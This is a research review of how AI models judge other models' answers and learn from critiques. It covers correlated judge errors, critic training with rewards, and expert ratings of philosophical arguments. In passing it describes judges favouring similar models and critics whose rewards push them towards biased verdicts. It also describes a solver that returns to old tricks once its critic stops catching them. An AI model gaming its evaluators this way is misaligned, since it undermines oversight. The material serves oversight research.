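similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

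In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time, since both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

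Nine AI judges marked answers by 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers.

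*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in a larger collection. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some of these shared mistakes could be errors in the answer key, which would affect the best models most because they make few other mistakes. But errors in the key can't explain why models from the same company agree more. Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers as the key for marking others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

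A judge's average accuracy doesn't show this problem and can even obscure it. Suppose a generator answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Two judges each answer 80 correctly as well, and each accepts an answer only if it matches its own. The first judge's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, and when it and the generator are both wrong, they give the same answer a third of the time. The second judge is wrong on 16 of the 20 questions the generator gets wrong and on only 4 others, and when it and the generator are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

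| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1.3 of 20 | 9.6 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 83% | 86% |
| Right answers among those accepted | 98% | 89% |

The second judge gives more correct verdicts than the first because it rarely rejects a right answer. But it accepts almost half of the wrong answers, and someone relying on its approval would be misled about five times as often. Testing it on answers by unrelated models wouldn't reveal this, because it accepts wrong answers at a high rate only when they come from models that share its mistakes.

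Adding more judges doesn't solve this. The earlier figure of two independent votes from nine models comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The models, from seven families, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items.

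The "right" label was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, a different kind of judge, also share errors with language models. It lists disagreement between the human raters as one of several possible causes but can't separate their effects.

### Why other tests find evaluation weaker

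These results seem to conflict with tests on which models judge worse than they solve, in large part because the studies count different things as correct. Song and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and *Variation in Verification* check only the final answer. By that standard, a VAIR solution is correct, and a judge is right to accept it. A model can therefore improve its answers by filtering them and still be unable to recognise bad reasoning.

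How much choice the generator has probably matters too. The question about Blue Striped Axzazari has only one right answer, so producing it requires exact recall, while verifying it requires only recognition. A news article has many good summaries, and a model can write whichever comes most easily, but a judge has to assess whichever ones it is given. This may be why West and colleagues found models that wrote better than they judged, whereas Davidson and colleagues found that verification came first. Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task, and consider it an open question when each ability is ahead.

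Like summaries, arguments about conceptual questions can be written well in many ways. Shared mistakes are also much harder to study in these arguments. Researchers can count how often two models agree about an argument, but without an answer key they can't tell whether both models are right or both are wrong.

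## Training experiments that compare demonstrations with critiques

The evidence so far comes mostly from measuring existing models without training them further. In training experiments, researchers can teach a model to solve problems or to judge solutions, then measure how the other ability changes. They can also train copies of one model on the same problems, giving one copy demonstrations and another critiques. However, models wrote all the critiques in these experiments, so the results are limited evidence about learning from people.

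### Copied solutions, self-taught reasoning and labelled steps

The oldest method is to imitate human solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021), which introduced GSM8K, used this method. People wrote the problems and solutions, and the researchers trained a model to generate each solution from its problem. They also trained a second model to predict whether a solution was right, and used it to select from 100 of the first model's attempts at each problem. That helped about as much as making the first model thirty times larger.

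Imitation has two limits that more data doesn't easily fix. A written solution leaves out the false starts and checks that led to it. The model also trains only on other people's correct work, so it has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and others had the model write the reasoning. The model attempts each question, and the developers keep its reasoning if the final answer is right, fine-tune on what they kept, and repeat. When the model fails, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. People only have to supply the answers. But the filter also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach a right answer, which is what VAIR consists of. Reinforcement learning with an answer key has largely replaced STaR. It also learns from the failed attempts that STaR discards, but it still rewards bad reasoning when the final answer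 is right.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested how well reward models select correct solutions to MATH problems, but did not use them to train a solver. Lightman and others at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of a model's solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct answer from a large pool of solutions 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers and 70% for taking the most common answer.

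Such labels are expensive, so later work automated the labelling. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. But this score measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is valid. A false remark that the model then ignores will score well, and a sound first step towards a difficult proof may score badly.

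### Critiques in place of answers

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) keeps the loss used for imitation but trains the model to imitate critiques instead of answers. Given a question x and an answer y, the model learns to produce a critique c, so training maximises log P(c | x, y). This training never includes answering questions, but at test time the model has to answer them, with no critique involved.

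The training set had 50,000 questions from educational websites, about two thirds of them mathematical. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 56% of the answers correct, so the trained model learned to confirm good answers as well as to criticize bad ones. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
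| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques GPT-4o wrote | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they have the same teacher. Models trained on critiques score 3.5 to 11.8 points higher. Length doesn't explain the gap, since critiques about as long as ordinary answers still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.2. The critiques also didn't have to be excellent. Wang and colleagues found errors in about a fifth of the 50 they inspected, and critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0, still slightly better than GPT-4o's own answers.

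Critique training may have an advantage partly because imitation does harm. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower after training on GPT-4o's answers than before, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. The models tested had already been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, and copying may have replaced effective habits with the teacher's format. Critique training might do less of this damage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it also raised the models' original scores by 7 to 19 points. It is also possible that critiques of wrong answers often include the right ones, which would make them partly demonstrations.

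The model still couldn't critique its own answers reliably. When Wang and colleagues had it critique and revise them, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it missed real errors and objected to correct solutions. So learning to write critiques can improve a model's problem solving even when its critiques aren't reliable enough to guide revisions.

Models do appear to learn more from critiques written by a better critic. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model fine-tuned on its own critiques raised its score on a mathematics competition from 23.3% to 33.3% by correcting its answers, and one fine-tuned on critiques by DeepSeek-R1 reached 40%. However, the competition has 30 problems, so the two models' final scores differ by only two problems.

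*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) gives the student model a flawed answer and a teacher's critique, and trains it to produce the improved answer instead of writing a critique itself. The paper reports better mathematics scores than Critique Fine-Tuning across five model families. According to the paper, training a model to write critiques can make its ordinary answers drift towards the format of a critique.

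### Whether learning to judge teaches solving

A written critique teaches several things at once, including whether the work is right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained a model on this verdict alone, without supplying any critiques. The model solves mathematics problems, and its solutions are checked against an answer key. It then sees each solution again and judges whether it is right. Reinforcement learning rewards only this judgment. Half the solutions in each batch are right and half are wrong, so always giving the same verdict does no better than guessing.

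They compared this with ordinary training to solve. Solving is the average over six benchmarks, and judging is accuracy on solutions by another model.

| Qwen2.5 size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
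| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, while learning to solve doesn't improve judging. The first claim holds up fairly well, though the comparison is weak for the smallest model, at 1.5B, because training to solve hardly helped it. With voting over many attempts, that training raised its accuracy on MATH-500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%. The second claim fails at 7B, where training to solve improved judging by 4.4 points and training to judge improved it by 5.0. Three small models can't show whether the asymmetry disappears permanently as models grow, but it would be rash to assume that it persists.

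Practice at judging should help a model solve mathematics problems, because a model that judges an answer by working it out itself is also practising solving. This wouldn't work on questions where the model can't derive the answer.

The two kinds of training still seem to complement each other. The 7B model scored 40.3 when training alternated between them, higher than with either alone. Training to judge also made its solutions shorter, at about 1,150 tokens instead of 4,460.

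Critics can learn to judge solutions accurately without learning to give useful criticism. *RefCritic* (2025) fine-tuned critics on about 10,000 sampled critiques of mathematics solutions. The critics then judged solutions much more accurately, but the solver barely improved when it used their critiques to revise its answers. An obvious remedy is to reward the critic when the revision succeeds.

### Why a successful correction is a poor lesson in judging

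Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this remedy and found that it fails. In their set-up a solver answers, a critic says whether the answer is right and what to change, and the solver revises. Only the critic learns. Its first lessons were 6,000 critiques by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, which the researchers filtered by whether they led to a right answer. Reinforcement learning came next, with three candidate rewards:

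- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
- The same, minus 1 if the first answer was already right.
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

None of these rewards depends on the critic's verdict. If the critic spots an error that the solver can't fix, it gets the same reward as if it had missed the error. If it calls a right answer wrong and the solver repeats that answer, the critic loses nothing. The second reward has the same problem, because it subtracts an amount the critic can't influence, which leaves the best critique unchanged.

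Worse, the solver's reactions distort the critic's verdict. Suppose approval leaves an answer unchanged, while an objection leads the solver to repair 20% of wrong answers and spoil 40% of right ones. If the critic thinks an answer is right with probability p, then under the first reward approving earns p and objecting earns 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p). Objecting earns more only when p is below a third, so the reward favors approving an answer the critic considers 60% likely to be wrong. Under the third reward, approving earns 0.2p and objecting earns 0.12p + 0.2(1 − p). The threshold rises to 71%, so the reward favors objecting to an answer the critic considers 65% likely to be right.

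Xi and colleagues saw both distortions. The critic became too conservative with the first two rewards, encouraging the solver to keep its answers, and too aggressive with the third. In each case, it got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

The solution has two stages. The first rewards the critic only when its verdict agrees with the answer key. The second rewards successful revisions, but still gives some reward for correct verdicts and penalises the critic for drifting from its first-stage version. The table shows the results when solver and critic are both Qwen2.5-3B. "Imitation" is the critic after fine-tuning on the 6,000 critiques.

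| Test | Solver alone | Best constant verdict | Right verdicts: imitation | Right verdicts: two stages | Revised answers: imitation | Revised answers: two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36.9% | 63.1% | 66.5% | 82.8% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 66.0% | 76.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 46.5% | 56.7% |

The third column, which isn't in the paper, shows that the imitating critic had learned little about judging answers on MATH, where rejecting every answer would have been almost as accurate. The two-stage critic is clearly better, but its 16-point gain in verdict accuracy on MATH raised final-answer accuracy by only 4.4 points, because a solver told that its answer is wrong can't always fix it.

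Larger critics trained in the same ways did badly with a stronger solver and unfamiliar problems. Xi and colleagues paired 7B critics with a 72B solver on TheoremQA, a set of questions requiring university-level theorems, where the solver was right 21.4% of the time. Critics trained by the other methods judged 21% to 23% of the answers correctly, about what they would have scored by approving everything. The two-stage critic reached 46.6%, still far below the 78.6% it would have scored by rejecting everything. Final accuracy rose by two points. This is probably the paper's most discouraging result for anyone hoping to supervise a strong model with a weaker one.

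*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) had more encouraging results. On competition mathematics, a critic that could solve only 40% of the problems still improved a model that solved 72% of them by itself. The improvement was smaller when the critiques were bad.

### A critic that learns from the expert's answers

All the training with rewards so far needed an answer key. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the key with expert demonstrations, which the model isn't asked to copy. One model plays both a solver and a critic. The solver reasons about a question and gives an answer. The critic sees this answer beside the expert's, reasons about the pair, and either says which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the solver gets 1 when the critic picks the wrong one. Both get partial credit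 for a tie. On mathematics, a tie gives the critic 0.55, so naming an answer is the better choice only when it has more than a 55% chance of being right. The solver receives only the verdict, so nobody has to supply critiques.

The demonstrations were GPT-5's solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and the reference answers to DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems.

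| Training | Countdown (1.5B model) | DeepMath (7B model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| Imitating the expert's answers | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Imitating them with reasoning the untrained model added | 12.5% | 48.6% |
| Solver against critic | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | 57.7% | 66.2% |

The imitation baselines are weaker than they look. DeepMath includes worked reasoning, but Cai and colleagues discarded it for every method because their own method can't use it. The results therefore show that training with a learned critic gets more out of final answers alone than imitation does, but not that it beats imitating good worked solutions.

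The game is also hard to keep stable. Without the solver's old answers to train on, the critic stopped catching earlier tricks and the solver went back to using them, which cut the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%. When the critic had to decide without reasoning first, it always output a tie and the solver learned nothing.

### Critiques of an agent's own mistakes

It is hard to tell from *Critique Fine-Tuning* whether the explanation in a critique adds anything to the correction. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, using AI agents that take many actions in a row. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop for a product that meets a customer's requirements. In τ²-Bench, it handles airline and retail customers under a written policy.

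The student agent first attempts the tasks. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviews every action, and for each mistake it writes a critique and a corrected action. Training keeps the mistake in the record, adds a message that the action was wrong, and teaches the student to write the critique followed by the correction. In use, the agent just acts, and nobody asks it for critiques. Averaged over four students and both environments, the success rates were:

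| What the student learns to write after a mistake | Success |
|---|---|
| (No training) | 42.8% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed from the record | 51.2% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake kept | 52.5% |
| Critique only | 57.4% |
| Critique and corrected action | 59.5% |

Critiques alone beat corrections alone in all eight combinations of student and environment. The average gap was 5 points, but it falls to about 3 without one student's result on WebShop, where the gap was nearly 18. A critique can also imply the right action, so the comparison doesn't fully separate explanation from correction. It is still the best evidence here that students learn something from an explanation that they don't learn from a bare correction.

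The expert could see the reference actions and the criteria for success, which human critics often can't. Without this information, its critiques helped much less, and the three smaller students scored 7.5 points lower on τ²-Bench on average. The smallest student scored 34.2% with critiques from an uninformed expert, slightly less than with corrected actions alone from an informed one. Telling the expert in detail what kinds of mistakes to look for mattered less than letting it see the answers.

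Imitating the expert's full demonstrations had opposite effects in the two environments. On WebShop, the students' scores fell to between 15% and 19%, well below their untrained scores, although the expert outperformed all of them. They kept searching until they ran out of turns, apparently because they had learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. On τ²-Bench, demonstrations beat critiques for two of the three students, and an equal mixture of both worked even better for those two. Wang and colleagues had found that adding demonstrations to critiques made their mathematics model worse, so there is no general rule about mixing them yet.

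Zeng and colleagues also compared three starting points for reinforcement learning with one student model: untrained, trained on demonstrations, and trained on critiques. The version trained on demonstrations earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning than the untrained version, but did no better on new tasks. The version trained on critiques scored about 5 points higher on new tasks than either.

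### Sound reasoning and its style

The WebShop students copied an expert's manner without learning its judgement. The same can happen with reasoning, where it is harder to see. A model may learn to write that it is checking its work because good solutions contain such phrases. Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most of these apparent checks had little effect on the final answer.

In one test, GPT-4.1 rewrote the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve problems did only slightly better than the untrained one. This is better evidence of real checking than a count of phrases that suggest checking, although a model could also succeed by ignoring the flawed beginning and starting again.

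One published Countdown solution shows that answer-based rewards can leave errors in a model's reasoning uncorrected. The model has to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6. It tries one combination after another and comments on whether each result is too high or too low. Several of these comments are false, such as calling 36 and 50 too low. On its twentieth attempt, the model finds 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24 and marks it as correct. The training does not discourage the false comments, because the critic compares only answers.

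*Critique-Guided Distillation* reports that the gains depend on how specific and relevant the critiques are. This suggests that the student learns from the critiques' content, at least in mathematics, and not only from exposure to a capable model's prose. If exposure alone explained the gains, vague or irrelevant critiques should work about as well as good ones. A more direct test would be to have models grade VAIR before and after critique training.

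### Where no key settles who is right

Some of the gains extend beyond mathematics and code. Critique training raised the score of Wang and colleagues' model from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It also raised the model's score for general conversation on MT-Bench from 4.8 to 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.4 when the model was trained to copy GPT-4o's answers. These results conflict with the warning in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* that critique training erodes general abilities. One reason may be that the model was originally a mathematics model with no chat training, so it had little general ability to lose.

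For open-ended tasks, researchers usually replace the answer key with another model. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on dialogue, summaries and question answering as well as mathematics and code. For each critique, the original model wrote five revisions, and Qwen2.5-72B compared each revision with the first answer twice, switching their order the second time. The critic's reward was the share of comparisons that the revisions won. With GPT-4 as the judge in testing, revisions guided by a small trained critic beat the original answers 81% of the time, up from 71% before training. Training the critic on which critiques the judge model preferred raised the figure only to 72%, so those preferences are evidently a poor guide to which critiques help.

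But when models revised their own answers without a separate critic, GPT-4 chose the revisions 73% of the time. These scores can't show whether almost any second attempt is better than the first or GPT-4 is biased toward the way revised answers look. Xi and colleagues' test on news summaries has a similar weakness, because they used the same reward model to train the critic and to measure its success.

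Poetry was the only task in these experiments with human demonstrations and no answer key. Cai and colleagues trained on about 40,000 published poems. After training with the critic, the 7B model wrote poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human ones 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after plain imitation. They then used the critic to choose among a model's own attempts in a knockout tournament. On DeepMath, choosing from 16 answers raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. On poetry, the 7B model's win rate stayed at 25%, although a 3B model gained almost 5 points. The critic had therefore helped the 7B model write better poems, as judged by GPT-5, but did not help pick out the best of them.

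The two-stage method has the same difficulty with conceptual questions, because its first stage requires knowing which verdicts are right. Ratings by human experts are the closest available substitute for an answer key to these questions.

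## Expert-rated arguments on questions without an answer key

Cooper and colleagues had experts rate arguments about conceptual questions without settling the questions. They support this approach with four claims: people disagree less about arguments than about conclusions, an argument is easier to evaluate alongside others, scoring an argument's separate qualities is sometimes easier than giving it one overall score, and evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions.

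Their example is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. If Alice proposes it, Bob could object that our intuitions about trolley problems depend on more than the consequences of an action, or that the theory breaks down when infinite amounts of good are at stake. People who disagree about utilitarianism could still agree that the objection from intuition is more central, and that the objection about infinity is harder to dispute but hardly matters if Alice limited her theory to finite cases.

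Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognize the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. However, it is easier to agree that an argument is important than to agree on whether it succeeds, which is what the ratings have to measure.

### The dataset and its rubric

The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset has grown since the 2025 paper and now contains 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 expert ratings. Its topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version.

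Of the seven scores, centrality and strength matter most, and the rubric defines them so that they can be multiplied. Their product is the proportion by which the critique should reduce the confidence of someone who found the position convincing. Suppose someone argues that Z has a 75% chance of being true because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would make Z true. Refuting X would lower Z's chance to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only half succeeds in refuting X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17.

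The overall mark starts from this product. Raters can raise it for insight and lower it for errors or vagueness, so a perfect refutation in an otherwise confused text might get 0.5. Appeals to authority get no credit for strength. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Correctness covers every claim in the critique, whether or not the claim helps refute the position, so a worthless critique can still get full marks for correctness.

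One of the positions is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. Both look like plain descriptions of Aunt Dahlia, yet together they imply that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. The word appears only in a report of what she believes, and someone who rejects morality altogether could accept that report. Another critique is that the "ought" comes in with the claim that all her beliefs are true, because this implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

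Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9. It wrote that the premise describes a belief, but that the belief's content "smuggles in" a moral claim anyway. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model gives a wrong verdict without much reasoning. The example suits their thesis because readers can see that the critique targets the wrong premise without having a view on whether "ought" can follow from "is".

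### How far the experts agreed

Four people rated the same 52 critiques independently, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours, and were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings as the average difference between their scores, with the overall mark counting for half. The raters' initial scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their final scores were 0.06 to 0.07 away. The scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.17 away.

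The final figures probably make the raters look better than they are, because discussion can make people agree whether or not they are right, and the average includes each rater's own scores. Ratings from people working separately are better evidence. On the 209 critiques that Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208. The experts therefore agreed with each other noticeably more than the best model of 2025 agreed with them.

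This shows that people can rate arguments fairly consistently, but not that they agree more about arguments than about conclusions, because Cooper and colleagues give no comparable figures for how much the raters agreed about the positions. Their closest evidence is one critique whose strength the raters agreed on despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. Asking the same people how plausible they find each position would allow a direct comparison.

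One of the three disagreements that stayed large after the discussion was about the claim that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose legs the government removed at birth. Both have lived with the same limitation, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues concede that the intuitions behind such ratings are often closely related to people's views on the conclusion, so rating arguments doesn't always avoid the original dispute.

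In another case, the position is that households should be relocated, if necessary, until every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have considered that right and decided that equality mattered more.

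Differences of interpretation caused more trouble than differences of opinion, which supports the claim about context. For example, one position is that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular. Many people find this view attractive, but it has well-known objections, and the raters had to decide whether to take those into account. They would not have had to decide this if the position text had discussed the objections.

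The claim about separate scores had less support. One critique argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces them to vote strategically. Four raters gave it strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Raters can often describe the same critique as either a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product of strength and centrality when they score models.

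The remaining claim, that rating arguments helps people reach conclusions, is untested here. Suppose two critiques of a position each have a product of 0.5. A reader should keep a quarter of the original confidence if the critiques are independent, but half if they make the same point in different words. Ratings of individual critiques don't distinguish these cases, and someone weighing dozens of arguments would face this problem repeatedly.

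### How well models match the ratings

Cooper and colleagues compare models mainly by how they rank critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques, the loss is zero if the model puts them in the experts' order, the difference between the experts' overall marks if it reverses them, and half that difference if it rates them equal. The *weighted pairwise ranking error* averages this loss over all pairs for a position, then over positions.

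Suppose the experts rate three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model swaps the first two. That pair adds 0.4 to the total and the other two pairs add nothing, so the model's error is 0.4 / 3, or 0.13. Reversing the whole order would give an error of (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.53, and random guessing would give half of that on average.

Ranking avoids a problem with simpler measures such as mean squared error, which can favor a judge that doesn't distinguish good critiques from bad ones. Most critiques in the 2025 dataset were bad, with an average overall mark only a little above 0.3. A judge that gave every critique this mark would have had a lower mean squared error than all but a few of the best models.

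On the 2025 dataset, random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, o3-pro 0.083, Claude Opus 4.1 0.090 and GPT-4o 0.146, while the very small GPT-4.1 nano did no better than chance. Newer and larger models from the same company were usually better, so general ability seems to help with judging arguments.

Extra thinking made little difference to these models. It lowered the error of Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't transfer. However, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that reasoning lowered the error of the newer Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050.

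These two comparisons measure different things. In 2025, every model was prompted to think step by step, so the versions without extended thinking could still reason before giving a mark. Opus 4.8 in its "no reasoning" condition had to give a mark straight away. Newer models may have learned to think about philosophy, or a little reasoning may always have helped, with more adding nothing.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

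In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine LMCA with two other tests. They hope that measuring conceptual reasoning will make it easier to improve, so that models can help with AI safety sooner. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) objects that the same skill would make misaligned models more dangerous.

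| Test | Task | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate critiques as the experts did | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give logically consistent probabilities and preferences | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer questions about decision theory | 20% | 100 |

According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall marks and the experts' average marks, multiplied by 100. Its ceiling is 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge wouldn't reproduce them exactly. With the weights above, the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

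On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The index alone gives only a minimum for how well Opus 5 judges arguments. Even with full marks on the other two tests, the model would have needed 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling, and loosely expect models to start reaching it around the middle of 2027.

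ACCoRD tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent, which requires neither an answer key nor a rater. If a model gives a 30% chance that an AI system is conscious and another copy gives a 35% chance that it is conscious and can suffer, at least one figure must be wrong, because a combination of two claims can't be more probable than either claim alone. The dataset has nearly 14,000 such constraints, all generated by models, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked by hand. Violating a constraint proves that there is an error somewhere, but a model with a coherent set of false beliefs would still get a perfect score.

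DTBench covers situations where someone can predict an agent's choice or where the agent deals with copies of itself. The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which involves two boxes. One contains a small sum, and a reliable predictor has put a large sum in the other only if it expects you to take that box alone. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a question about a version with transparent boxes, in which Alice must decide whether to wear a sleep mask so she can't see what is inside.

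Whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem is a conceptual question, but working out what follows from a given set of assumptions often isn't. Epoch AI describes the 407 questions in the index as having objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. Another 130 questions ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, and don't count towards the score. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the scored questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. But it ranked below Opus 5 on the whole index, so a model can be nearly perfect on questions with correct answers without being the best at judging arguments on questions that lack them.

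### Training a model on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether a model can learn from the experts' ratings without seeing their reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to read a position and a critique and immediately output one digit from 0 to 9. The model's rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each, so one run is enough.

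The training target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²), L = − Σ q(d) log p(d)

Here μ is the expert's rating converted to the 0–9 scale, p(d) is the model's probability for the digit d, and σ sets the width of the curve. If the expert gave 0.5, which is 4.5 on this scale, then with σ = 1 the target puts 35% on each of 4 and 5, 13% on each of 3 and 6, and very little on the rest. A loss based only on the average would be just as low for a model that put half its probability on 0 and half on 9. Using the curve as the target penalises that split heavily but near misses only slightly, which makes sense when the expert could as easily have given 0.45.

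The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways. After three passes through the training set, the model ranked unseen critiques better in all five. On average, it closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one of the five divisions, they also tried twelve passes:

| Test critiques | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
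|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Training for twelve passes used only 262 critiques, compared with 343 for three passes, and still halved the original error. The untrained model probably already had much of the knowledge it needed to judge these critiques, and the ratings taught it which of their features to act on. However, the twelve-pass result comes from a single division of the data. With three passes, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on the Mandarin translations in two of the five divisions.

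Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them 0.72 on average and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. It gave 42 equally bad human-written critiques 0.62 on average and rated 10% of them 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none in either group 0.9 or higher.

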